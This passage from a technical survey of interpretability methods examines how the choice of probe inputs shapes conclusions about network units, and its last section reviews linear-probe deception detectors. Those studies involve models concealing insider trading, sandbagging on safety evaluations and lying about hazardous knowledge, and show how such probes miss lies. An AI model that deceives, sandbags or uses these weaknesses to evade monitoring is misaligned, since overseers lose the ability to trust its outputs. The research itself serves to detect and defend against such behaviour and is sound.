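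Changing only one property of a text is hard. If a researcher replaces "France" with "Spain" in "Paris is in France", the statement becomes false, but it also becomes less probable and names a different country. A control pair can test whether the change of country explains the result. The same swap in "She has never been to France" doesn't turn a true statement into a false one, so if the activation changes by as much there, the unit is probably responding to the word. This control doesn't separate the effect of falsehood from the effect of lower probability.

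Language models can write pairs in bulk, but these tend to be less closely matched. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) built datasets to train linear classifiers for ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They used 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg as templates. GPT-4o wrote pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without it, that both followed a template's sentence structure. A separate prompt then relabelled every text, and the team kept only pairs whose labels differed. This left between 8,296 and 15,350 texts per concept.

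The templates control the structure of the sentences but not their content. In the team's sample pair for ambition, Jake aims for a million followers this year, while Sarah just needs her followers to see something. If numbers and deadlines are common in the ambitious texts, a classifier could learn to detect those instead of ambition. As one check, the team retrained the classifier on shuffled labels to see whether its accuracy fell. This wouldn't reveal the problem, because a number detector's accuracy would fall too.

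### Crossing two properties

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of how a property that never varies can mislead. A network learns to tell cats from dogs using photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. It may have learned to recognise cats, or a rule that gives the same answers when the pixel is red and the opposite answers when it is yellow, and the photographs fit both rules equally well.

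A factorial design avoids this by including every combination of the properties. To find out whether a unit follows falsehood or unlikelihood, a researcher needs four groups of statements:

| | Likely wording | Unlikely wording |
|---|---|---|
| True | Lightning can strike the same place twice | Paris is heavier than a spoon |
| False | Lightning never strikes the same place twice | Paris is lighter than a spoon |

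The researcher can measure how likely each statement is by computing the probability the network gives to its tokens. Each group should contain many statements on varied subjects, with similar lengths across groups.

The effect of falsehood is the average difference between false and true statements when likelihood stays the same. If m is the average activation in a group, with T and F for true and false and L and U for likely and unlikely, then

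$$\text{effect of falsehood} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{FL} - m_{TL}) + (m_{FU} - m_{TU})\right]$$

and the effect of unlikelihood is the same calculation with the two properties swapped. The next table gives average activations for four invented units.

| What the unit follows | True, likely | True, unlikely | False, likely | False, unlikely | Effect of falsehood | Effect of unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
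| Unlikelihood | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Falsehood | 0.2 | 0.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Exactly one of the two | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary corpus might contain almost nothing but likely truths and unlikely falsehoods. A researcher who used it would see only the "true, likely" and "false, unlikely" columns, where the first three units look nearly identical, and could label all of them "falsehood". The missing columns show that only one of the three deserves the label. (Even that unit might not detect lies, since people can say false things that they believe.)

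The last two units show why all four averages are worth reporting. A unit that needs both properties has the same two average effects as one that adds 2.0 for each property separately. A unit that fires on exactly one of the properties has no average effect of either, although each property changes its activation by 4.0. The interaction, which is the effect of falsehood among unlikely statements minus its effect among likely ones, distinguishes these units. It is 4.0 for the unit that needs both. Estimating the interaction takes more data, because its standard error is twice that of either average effect if activations vary equally in all four groups.

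David, Vinje and Gallant tested three of the four combinations of image type and timing, omitting gratings with natural timing. They could therefore measure the effect of timing only with natural images, and could not tell whether it would be the same with gratings.

A theorem in the paper by Aaronson and colleagues helps explain when results from such artificial collections carry over. If a rule fits enough examples, and both it and the true rule depend on only a few properties, it will usually also work on a new population, provided the old and new populations overlap sufficiently on the properties that either rule uses. The populations can differ in any other way. For a unit, the true rule determines when it fires, and the fitted rule is our description of that. Controlled statements therefore don't have to resemble real traffic in every respect.

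It is hard to know which properties the unit uses. A researcher who crosses falsehood with likelihood may never think of crossing either with the length of the conversation. Crossing every property isn't practical, because ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations. Editing real inputs instead of writing isolated sentences helps, because changing one statement in a real transcript leaves the rest with its natural length, format and subject.

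### Images optimised to activate a unit

Feature visualization creates an input for a unit from scratch. A program starts with random pixels, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, and changes them all slightly in the direction that raises it:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

Here η is a small step size. After many repetitions, usually with constraints that keep the picture smooth, the result may show fur, wheels or a texture. Text needs a different search, because a program can't change a word by a tiny amount.

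Optimising an image to activate a unit is appealing because it doesn't depend on a corpus. If a unit responds to snow, but every snowy photograph in the probe set also contains a ski, an optimised image might show the snow alone. However, optimisation is an extreme form of selection by activation, and the resulting image can be very unlike anything the network normally receives.

*Don't Trust Your Eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether optimised images explain how a network processes natural ones. The researchers built circuits into a network that made its optimised images show arbitrary patterns, unrelated to what the network did with natural photographs. This proves only that optimised images can mislead, but the team also found that unmodified networks process them very differently from natural images, and proved that the optimisation method is reliable only for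 a very small class of functions. An image processed in an unusual way could still show the right concept, so these results give reason to doubt optimised images without showing how often they are wrong.

An earlier experiment measured the usefulness of optimised images more directly. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021), participants predicted which of two new photographs would strongly activate a unit. They were right 82% of the time after seeing optimised images and 92% after seeing strongly activating natural photographs, against 50% for guessing. Optimised images therefore helped participants predict how a unit responds to photographs, but natural photographs helped more and are easier to obtain.

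Experiments on brains suggest that synthetic inputs are a demanding test of claims that should hold for every input, but much weaker evidence of what a unit usually does. Victor reports that computer-generated images can drive neurons in the visual cortex beyond the range of activity that natural images produce. Such images have also revealed large differences between real neurons and network models of them.

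### Units that respond to something missing

Top-activating photographs and optimised images show only what an active unit's input contains, so neither shows which concepts suppress the unit. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) studied neurons that respond partly to the absence of a concept. They define a neuron as encoding an absence if adding the concept to an input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can have a positive connection to one concept and a negative connection to another, so that it fires when the first is present and the second is absent. Every input that activates it strongly will lack the second concept, so someone looking only at those inputs would not think to mention it.

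To look for such neurons, the team took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before a classifier's output. They pasted a small patch into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The patches came from parts of images that had activated the unit most, from parts that had activated it least, or from random places.

| Patch added | Average activation, VGG19 | Average activation, ResNet-50 |
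|---|---|---|
| None | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| Random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| Most activating | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| Least activating | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The least activating patches removed 68% of the activation in VGG19 and 83% in ResNet-50. Random patches removed only about a tenth, so the unnatural look of a pasted patch can't explain the drop. A vision transformer showed a smaller effect in the same direction. Channels that responded to one breed of dog were often suppressed by features of a similar breed, which would help a classifier tell the two apart.

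Pasting a concept into an image tests whether it suppresses a neuron, which can't be inferred just from the neuron being inactive where the concept appears. An older method can label a neuron "NOT water", for example, if the neuron's active regions don't overlap with water in the probe images. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in the concepts that this method had marked "NOT", activations fell no further than with random patches, so the neurons had merely been inactive where those concepts appeared.

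The inputs with the lowest activations may not reveal which concepts suppress a unit, because many units have an activation of zero on all of them. A zero can mean that something suppressed the unit or that nothing excited it. Hesse and colleagues therefore look for inputs that minimise the unit's value before the network sets negative values to zero. They point out that Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations cover the whole range of activations but still miss suppression in such networks, because they use the values after this step. For an SAE latent, a researcher can do the same as Hesse and colleagues, or add a concept suspected of suppressing the latent to inputs that already activate it.

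The team's second experiment shows how crossing can reveal whether a classifier uses the absence of a feature as evidence. They trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch beside it and no malignant one did. They then trained two more versions, one penalised only for using the patch's presence as evidence for "benign", and the other also penalised for using its absence as evidence for "malignant". The table gives each version's accuracy on all four combinations of lesion type and presence or absence of the patch.

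| Penalty | Benign, patch | Malignant, no patch | Benign, no patch | Malignant, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99% | 4% | 0% |
| For presence | 96% | 88% | 66% | 17% |
| For presence and absence | 91% | 88% | 74% | 43% |

Without patches, the version with both penalties averages 81% over the two kinds of lesion, the same as a classifier trained on unbiased photographs. Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method removes the bias. But in the last column, adding a patch cuts accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%, so the classifier still relies heavily on the patch. Tests on photographs without patches or with the original pairing can't reveal this.

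These results come only from image classifiers, but a language model could easily have the same kind of unit. For example, a hypothetical unit might fire when an agent reports success without citing evidence. Its top examples would all be reports of success, so the obvious label would be "success". To discover that the unit also depends on the lack of evidence, a researcher would have to add a line of test output to those reports and see the activation fall.

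### Agents that write test inputs

An agent can automate this kind of experiment. Liu and colleagues' agent for SAE latents, for example, tests and revises its own descriptions. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) gave a vision-language model tools to generate and edit images and to find the photographs that most activate a unit in an image model.

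Such an agent can concentrate on the weak points of a description, which a fixed probe set can't do. But it can also write tests that are too easy. Suppose it describes the unit as detecting falsehood, when the unit actually follows unlikelihood. If it writes 20 absurd falsehoods and 20 obvious truths, the unit will respond as predicted to all 40, and the wrong description will get a perfect score. It is better to instruct the agent to name a rival description and write inputs for which the two predict different responses. Common misconceptions and strange truths do this for "false" and "unlikely", and a few of each would be enough to reject the wrong description.

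The inputs also reflect the tendencies of the model that writes them. A model asked for deceptive messages, for example, may keep producing the same polite office emails. Some inputs won't have the requested property, which is why Abdelwahab and colleagues relabelled theirs. Nobody knows how likely an agent was to write any given real input, so weighting can't turn its results into an error rate for real traffic. An agent's counterexamples are still useful, since each one proves that the description has an exception.

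### Which inputs to use when

| Inputs | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of natural inputs | Measuring how often the unit fires in use, and on what | Can't separate properties that occur together |
| Minimal pairs and crossed groups | Finding which property changes the activation | Don't show how common each case is |
| Optimised images | Testing extremes and suggesting patterns the corpus lacks | May say little about ordinary inputs |
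| Inputs from an agent | Searching for exceptions to a description | Reflect the habits of the model that writes them |

For most claims, it makes sense to start with natural inputs, which suggest descriptions of the unit and show which properties tend to occur together. Crossed groups of inputs can then separate those properties, and an agent can look for exceptions. Finally, the researcher needs to return to natural inputs to find out what the result means in practice.

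For example, suppose the crossed groups show that a unit fires on every unlikely statement and no likely ones. In a random sample of traffic, 90% of statements are true and likely, 8% true and unlikely, 1% false and likely, and 1% false and unlikely. If the unit were used to detect false statements, it would catch half of them, and only one in nine of the statements it flagged would be false. Neither figure can be calculated from the crossed groups alone, because the researcher chose how many statements to put in each.

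This calculation assumes that the unit responds to real statements as it does to the constructed ones. The researcher can check this by testing whether the unit fires as predicted on 50 real statements of each kind. If it fires on many of the likely statements, some other property of the real statements is probably affecting it. Comparing the statements that activate the unit with those that don't may suggest which property to cross next.

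## Whether interventions and weight analysis avoid the problem

All the methods so far run inputs through a network and record which ones activate a unit. Some researchers prefer to change the unit's activation and see whether the network's output changes, since a coincidence in the corpus can't cause that change. Others study the weights without running any inputs. Both approaches remove some errors, but the conclusions usually drawn from them still depend on a choice of inputs.

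### Ablation, patching and steering

To ablate a unit, a researcher sets its activation to zero or to its average and lets the rest of the network run as usual. If the output changes, the network was using the unit on that prompt.

Patching copies an activation from one run into another. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example in which a researcher saves an activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and inserts it into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the activation carried information about the city.

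Steering adds a multiple of the unit's direction to the network's activations. This tests whether the unit can produce an effect, but the network may not use the unit that way in normal operation.

Interventions and weight analysis can answer questions that observation can't. Suppose the activations on every probe input vary along only the first of two axes, x₁. A network that computes x₁ and another that computes x₁ + 5x₂ could then give identical outputs on the whole probe set, but an intervention on x₂ would change only the second network's output. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove more generally that if an intervention moves activations in a direction in which the observed activations don't vary, no statistic computed from those activations and their outputs can determine the size of the effect, or even its sign.

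They also predicted the effects of ablating single latents in four pairs of a language model and an SAE. Predictions from the network's own gradients had the right sign in 91–97% of the cases where ablation had an effect, compared with only 17–35% for predictions from a regression of the output on the latent's activation. The regression probably scored below 50% because it used only the last token, so it predicted no change for latents that fired earlier in the prompt.

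### What an average effect leaves out

An intervention has a separate effect on each prompt, but researchers usually report the average:

$$\bar\tau = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_{\text{changed}}(x_i) - y(x_i)\right]$$

Here y is a measure of the output, such as the probability of the correct answer. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) averages the effects of patching attention heads (which move information between tokens) over a collection of datasets. Guo and colleagues average over prompts that share a task, an answer and a length. These averages are taken over a probe set, so gaps and wrong proportions in that set can bias them, just as they can bias a description's agreement rate.

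Suppose an intervention that strengthens a unit raises the output by 2 on 60% of prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40%. The average effect is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.8, yet the claim "this unit raises the output" is false for 40% of the prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.71 to 0.89. This interval covers only the average for this mixture of prompts, though it can look like strong evidence for the claim. If the prompts with a negative effect made up 80% of the target population, the average would be −0.4.

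*An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, a 2024 forum post, describes two real cases. One concerns indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". In one variant of the test prompts, the repeated name comes first in the opening pair, as it does here, and in the other it comes second. One SAE latent seemed important when the researchers averaged its effect over all the prompts, but its activations showed that it was involved only in the first variant. If each variant supplied half the prompts, the average would be half the latent's effect on the first variant.

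In the other case, a steering experiment with questions about gun rights, the average response rose smoothly as steering got stronger, but a significant fraction of the examples moved in the wrong direction. The post is an informal note without effect sizes, and its author had not rigorously tested whether the sentence variant explains the differences in the first case. However, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports patching results that are similarly mixed across tasks. Patching recovered the right answer at an average rate of only 0.10 to 0.30 across tasks and layers. At particular layers, the rate was 1.0 in most of the six models for tasks such as forming plurals and past tenses, but it was zero everywhere for the hardest tasks.

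The forum post's author recommends reporting the variance along with the mean, but the variance doesn't show how many prompts have a negative effect. In the invented example, 40% of the effects are negative, while a bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation (1.47) would have 29% below zero. Reporting the share of positive and negative effects in each stratum is more informative. This takes almost no extra work, because a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the intervention. A drug trial usually can't do this, since no patient can both take the drug and go without it at the same time.

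The choice of intervention can also change the conclusion. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that patching and ablation can give conflicting results for the same component. If two units each carry enough information to determine the model's answer, ablating either one alone changes nothing, but patching either one into another prompt can change the answer to that prompt. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses steering because it works despite such redundancy, but concedes that steering is off-distribution. Strong steering can create activations that no ordinary input produces, so it has some of the same weakness as images optimised to activate a unit.

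### Whether a latent has the same effect in every context

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (July 2026), Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues measured how much a latent's effect varies between contexts. They used three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 latents. For each latent, they took up to 64 contexts in which it was active, ran the model with and without it, and recorded how the score of every possible next token changed. This gave one vector of changes per context. They classed a latent's effect as consistent if these vectors pointed in similar directions, as measured by their average cosine similarity.

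One group of the tested latents helps the model recall which country a city is in. The table includes only latents with at least eight usable contexts.

| Type of SAE | Latents tested | One consistent direction | Some other low-dimensional pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 14.0% |
| TopK | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% |
| Matryoshka Batch TopK | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% |

The team also selected latents that were active on at least 90% of the prompts in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, applying a made-up rule or translating. Only three of these 239 selections had one consistent direction. Yet on a task with arbitrary word labels, removing nine of these latents together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left accuracy at 93.6% on average.

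A latent can fail this strict test of consistency even if it always helps the model copy the right word. It would raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, and those effects point in different directions even though both make the correct answer more likely. The results are therefore strong evidence against describing such a latent by a fixed list of words it promotes, or expecting one fixed push to reproduce its effect. They don't show whether the latent helps on some prompts and hurts on others, which would require measuring its effect on the correct answer in each context.

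### What activates a latent and what it promotes

What activates a unit can also differ from what the unit does to the output. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues compared the two for latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B. Their agent described the inputs that activate each latent and the tokens that become more likely when the latent is strengthened. For 215 of the 250 latents, both descriptions passed the team's tests.

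| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of latents | Activated by | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related concepts | 63.7% | tourism | "Malibu", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | British usage such as "whilst" and "enquiry" |

The descriptions therefore differed for 70.7% of the latents, but this figure depends on the definition of "same". The team counted a latent that responds to trucks and promotes "load" and "freight" as having different but related descriptions, and another reader might well call both "trucking". A language model made these classifications, and the team reviewed them. By default, the agent intervened at the token where the latent was most active, so the output descriptions may not hold where the latent is weakly active.

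Even with a looser definition, the two kinds of evidence about the tourism latent are not interchangeable. A team that wants to use the latent to detect discussion of tourism needs to know what activates it, and can't learn that from causal evidence that it promotes "Malibu". To steer the model, a team needs to know how the latent affects the output, which it can't infer from the label "tourism".

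### What the weights show without any inputs

Some claims about a unit follow from the weights alone. For example, a unit that adds two numbers that always lie between 0 and 1, subtracts 3, and sets negative results to zero can never fire. Multiplying a unit's output weights by the matrix that converts the final layer's activations into token scores also shows which tokens the unit promotes directly. Neo and colleagues used this method to find their next-token neurons. However, it leaves out effects that pass through later layers, which usually depend on the rest of the prompt.

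A network's stored numbers can contain information about its inputs. One task in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (2026) gave an AI model the weights of a small network and the statistics stored in its normalization steps. The model had to work out the means of the network's 12 inputs and the covariance of every pair. It succeeded on all 20 versions of the task, to within 0.001, without running the network. But the task stated that the inputs followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). The method also recovers the distribution of the inputs that produced the stored statistics, which may differ from that of the target population.

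To calculate how strongly a unit fires on average, one has to specify how the inputs are distributed. For example, take a unit that computes max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂), where each input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the two have a joint Gaussian distribution with correlation *r*. The sum 3x₁ + 4x₂ has variance 9 + 16 + 24*r*, so the expected activation is

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = \sqrt{\frac{25 + 24r}{2\pi}}$$

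| Correlation between the inputs | Expected activation |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0.74 |
| 0 | 1.99 |
| 0.9 | 2.72 |

These values are exact, but the weights 3 and 4 don't determine the correlation, which also depends on the input population.

### Estimating behaviour without sampling

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, hopes to make such estimates for whole networks. Its 2025 post *Competing with sampling* sets the goal of estimating how often a model's output would be catastrophic for inputs drawn from a distribution D. In the post's example, an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the model and of D shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million sampled inputs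 in total, whereas estimating the joint probability by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸.

ARC has no formal definition of what makes its estimates "mechanistic", but the main idea is never to assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network's input is a string of *n* bits, we expect an average output of 0 on structural grounds, and 100 tested inputs all give 1. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ unless it had a structural reason to expect the same output elsewhere. By this standard, any description based only on a probe set is a guess about the remaining inputs.

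*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest result so far. An MLP is a simple network of successive layers of neurons. The method starts with the means and covariances of the inputs, along with more complex statistics of the same family, and approximates how each layer changes them. For wide networks with *n* neurons per layer, it reaches a given accuracy about *n* times faster than sampling, if the required accuracy is high enough. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

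The advantage is larger for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. That many samples would have only about a 1% chance of containing the event. Such estimates could be very useful for safety claims about rare behaviour.

However, these networks had random weights and Gaussian inputs. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the method ignores complex statistics that training can make important. The method also often took longer to run than sampling, because the team had not optimised it for hardware. In *Returning to ARC*, an August 2026 post, the group's executive director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include explaining models trained on real-world data.

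Even complete success would leave someone to specify the input distribution. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at ARC writes that no analysis of a model can reveal how often people ask for homework help and how often for relationship advice. Somebody has to measure those frequencies. The post argues that sampling is safer for studying inputs than for studying a model, because training may have shaped the model to look good to its evaluators, while nothing has shaped the world's inputs to do so. This is a good reason to treat the two differently, but a sample of inputs can still leave some kinds out. If a team fits its description of the input distribution to English chats, a perfect estimator will give the right answer for English chats and may be badly wrong for Serbian ones.

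*Competing with sampling* also discusses a training scheme that searches for the distribution on which catastrophes are most likely, so researchers don't have to guess what users will ask. This scheme suits worst-case claims. But an unrestricted search could choose a distribution containing only a single harmful input, however strange, so researchers still have to decide which distributions to allow.

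## Probe sets for lying, deception and refusal

Researchers usually build a deception monitor by training a linear classifier on honest and deceptive text, and call the resulting direction "deception", "lying" or "truth". The training examples are a probe set, because they determine which direction gets the name. If every deceptive example also has some other property, the direction may track that property instead, and testing on new deceptive examples that share it won't reveal the mistake.

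### A favourable result and its threshold

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained such classifiers on Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. One training set placed simple factual statements after an instruction to be either honest or dishonest. The other used short role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive. The team then tested the classifiers on more realistic cases, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety evaluation (sandbagging).

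The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. The classifier caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of chat responses unrelated to deception. This is impressive for a direction that came from such simple examples, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues considered the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the classifier caught 73.2% of deceptive responses, a lower rate than first reported. AUROC doesn't use a threshold, so this correction should leave it unchanged.

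Any threshold also depends on the honest text used to set it. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that a classifier trained with the same pair of instructions flagged a lot of innocuous fiction. Suppose 5% of a company's traffic is fiction, and the classifier flags 30% of the fiction and 1% of everything else. The overall false-positive rate is 2.45%, and fiction causes about 60% of the false positives.

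A threshold set on unrelated chat can also miss every lie. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained a similar classifier and tested it on lies in which Llama 3.3 70B denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. The lies usually scored higher than honest answers from the same dataset, giving an AUROC of 0.936, but all 139 scored below the threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses.

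### Fifteen personas and three confounds

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (September 2026) asked whether such classifiers still recognise falsehoods when the model plays a character who believes them. They used 15 personas: five real-world (such as a flat-earther), five fictional (such as a citizen of Star Trek's Federation) and five historical (such as a medieval physician). A system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, set up each persona. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 yes/no questions twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, giving 8,916 responses. A language model and then one of the researchers checked that the persona's answer was clearly false and the assistant's was true.

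The team tested eight earlier classifiers, which differ mainly in their training data, and a version of one of them adapted to chat. At first, each answer followed the system prompt that had produced it, which was a persona prompt for false answers and the assistant prompt for true ones. A classifier that detected only personas would therefore get a perfect score. The shared-persona control removes this clue by placing both answers after the persona prompt. For example, "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist" precedes both the claim that the Moon landing was real and the claim that the government filmed it in Hollywood.

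Three more tests reverse associations that usually hold between truth and something else.

| Test | Set-up | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | A quiz awards points for wrong answers, and nearly all earlier answers were wrong | Very unlikely | Very likely |
| Persona belief | Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but the reply may agree or disagree | Contradicts Nora | Agrees with Nora |
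| Compliance | The answer to 7 + 6 must be in square brackets | "(13)" | "[11]" |

The next table gives the AUROCs for Llama, where 0 means that the classifier ranked every pair of answers backwards.

| Training examples | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
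| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts after "honest" or "untruthful" instructions | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Role-play with a motive for honesty or deceit | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers followed by "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
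| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
| New training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Every earlier classifier fails at least one of the three tests. All but one score below chance on compliance, and the exception ranks answers backwards on persona belief. The classifiers trained on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' two main training sets both do well with the original prompts, but the one trained on the instruction-based set scores below chance in the shared-persona control.

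Placing an answer after a prompt that didn't produce it doesn't by itself explain these drops. With both answers placed after the assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" classifier scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 after the persona prompt.

The three tests don't cover every confound. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" classifier scored at least 0.990 on all of them but only 0.171 in the shared-persona control, so some other confound must explain the low score. Results can also differ between models, even with the same kind of training data. The classifier trained on answers that repeat or contradict the system prompt scored 0.032 for compliance on Llama and 0.989 on Gemma 3.

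The two sets of instructions in the table differ by a single word, yet their shared-persona scores are 0.438 and 0.824. The classifiers also used different fitting methods and layers, and either difference could explain much of the gap.

The definition of a lie matters too. von Klinski and colleagues count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a default assistant. They chose this definition with safety in mind, because a user sees the same false content whatever the model's reason for writing it. But an actor playing a flat-earther isn't lying in the ordinary sense, so a classifier for intent to deceive might be right not to flag his claims. The compliance results are harder to excuse, because the shape of a bracket has nothing to do with deception.

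### How the new training set separates truth from compliance

The new set uses simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical elements, in three equally weighted formats. One has plain statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia". Another negates them, which matters because linear classifiers often fail when statements change from affirmative to negated (*Beyond Liars' Bench*, 2026).

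The third format, called forced-opposite, is the most important because it makes the true answer both unlikely and contrary to the system prompt. For instance, the system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set includes both possible replies and labels "Yes" as the honest one. Of the probability the models assigned to the two replies, more than 99% went to "No".

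A simplified model shows why this helps. Suppose each property *k* of an example shifts the activations by a fixed vector v_k. Let δ_k be the share of true examples with that property minus the share of false examples with it. The difference between the average activations for true and false examples is then

$$d = \sum_k \delta_k\, v_k$$

In the first two formats, the user asks the model to state a fact, so every true statement complies with the request and every false one doesn't. Truth and compliance therefore both have δ = 1, and *d* is the sum of their vectors. With the forced-opposite format added, two-thirds of the true examples comply and one-third of the false ones do, so δ for compliance falls to 1/3.

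In the compliance test, the true answer disobeys and the false one obeys. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the true answer's lead along *d* is

$$|v_{\text{truth}}|^2 - \delta_{\text{compliance}}\,|v_{\text{compliance}}|^2$$

Suppose the squared length is 1 for truth and 2 for compliance. Without the forced-opposite examples, the lead is 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier ranks the answers backwards. With them, the lead is 1 − 2/3 = +1/3, so it ranks them correctly. The team used logistic regression, which can reduce the influence of compliance further, because relying on compliance causes errors on a third of the training examples. Using equal numbers of examples for every combination of truth and compliance would reduce δ to zero.

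An experiment that changed one component at a time supports this explanation. Reading the activations at a different token and adding the chat format never raised the compliance score above 0.164. Adding the forced-opposite examples raised it to 1.000 and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to about 0.976. Leaving out the chemical elements made almost no difference.

Perfect scores on the three tests are unsurprising, since the same researchers designed the training set with those confounds in mind. The persona scores are better evidence, because the training set contains no personas. They also stayed high on the two Gemma models, where the average never fell below 0.900. But the score for one persona, a wizard from the Harry Potter books, fell to 0.693 in Gemma 3's shared-persona control. Every conversation was a single question and answer, so the scores don't cover cases where a model drifts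 into a persona over many turns, as models can.

### Classifiers that follow instructions and wording

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 classifiers on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair, set of facts, layer and choice of tokens to measure how much each one matters. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the set of facts explained only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

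The researchers conclude that these classifiers detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of what the model says. The design suggests a simpler explanation. The same facts follow both the honest and the dishonest instruction, so their effects largely cancel, and only the instruction separates the two groups. The researchers also discarded the last five tokens of each response to keep the classifier from seeing how the statement ends. The instruction pair would probably have the largest effect whether the classifier detected intent or only the after-effects of words like "deceptive". The result does show that a direction called "deception" can depend heavily on the wording of one sentence.

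No single wording of the instructions worked best on every dataset. Averaged over ten test datasets, the original instructions gave an AUROC of 0.689 and the best single alternative gave 0.721. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers chose, for each dataset, the best of the instructions written for specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. This last figure is optimistic because they chose after seeing the results. On new artificial datasets for 16 kinds of deception, the classifier built from the instructions for that kind beat the original in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in eight, compared with three expected by chance.

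A probe can also take a shortcut when the text itself describes the behaviour. A model's written reasoning may include a plan to fail a test on purpose, or the system prompt may ask it to. In 2026, *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sandbagging, bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It reported that removing such passages lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The paper also tested models trained to behave in these ways without putting the behaviour into words. For these models, AUROC was 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89 on unfiltered text, and 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74.

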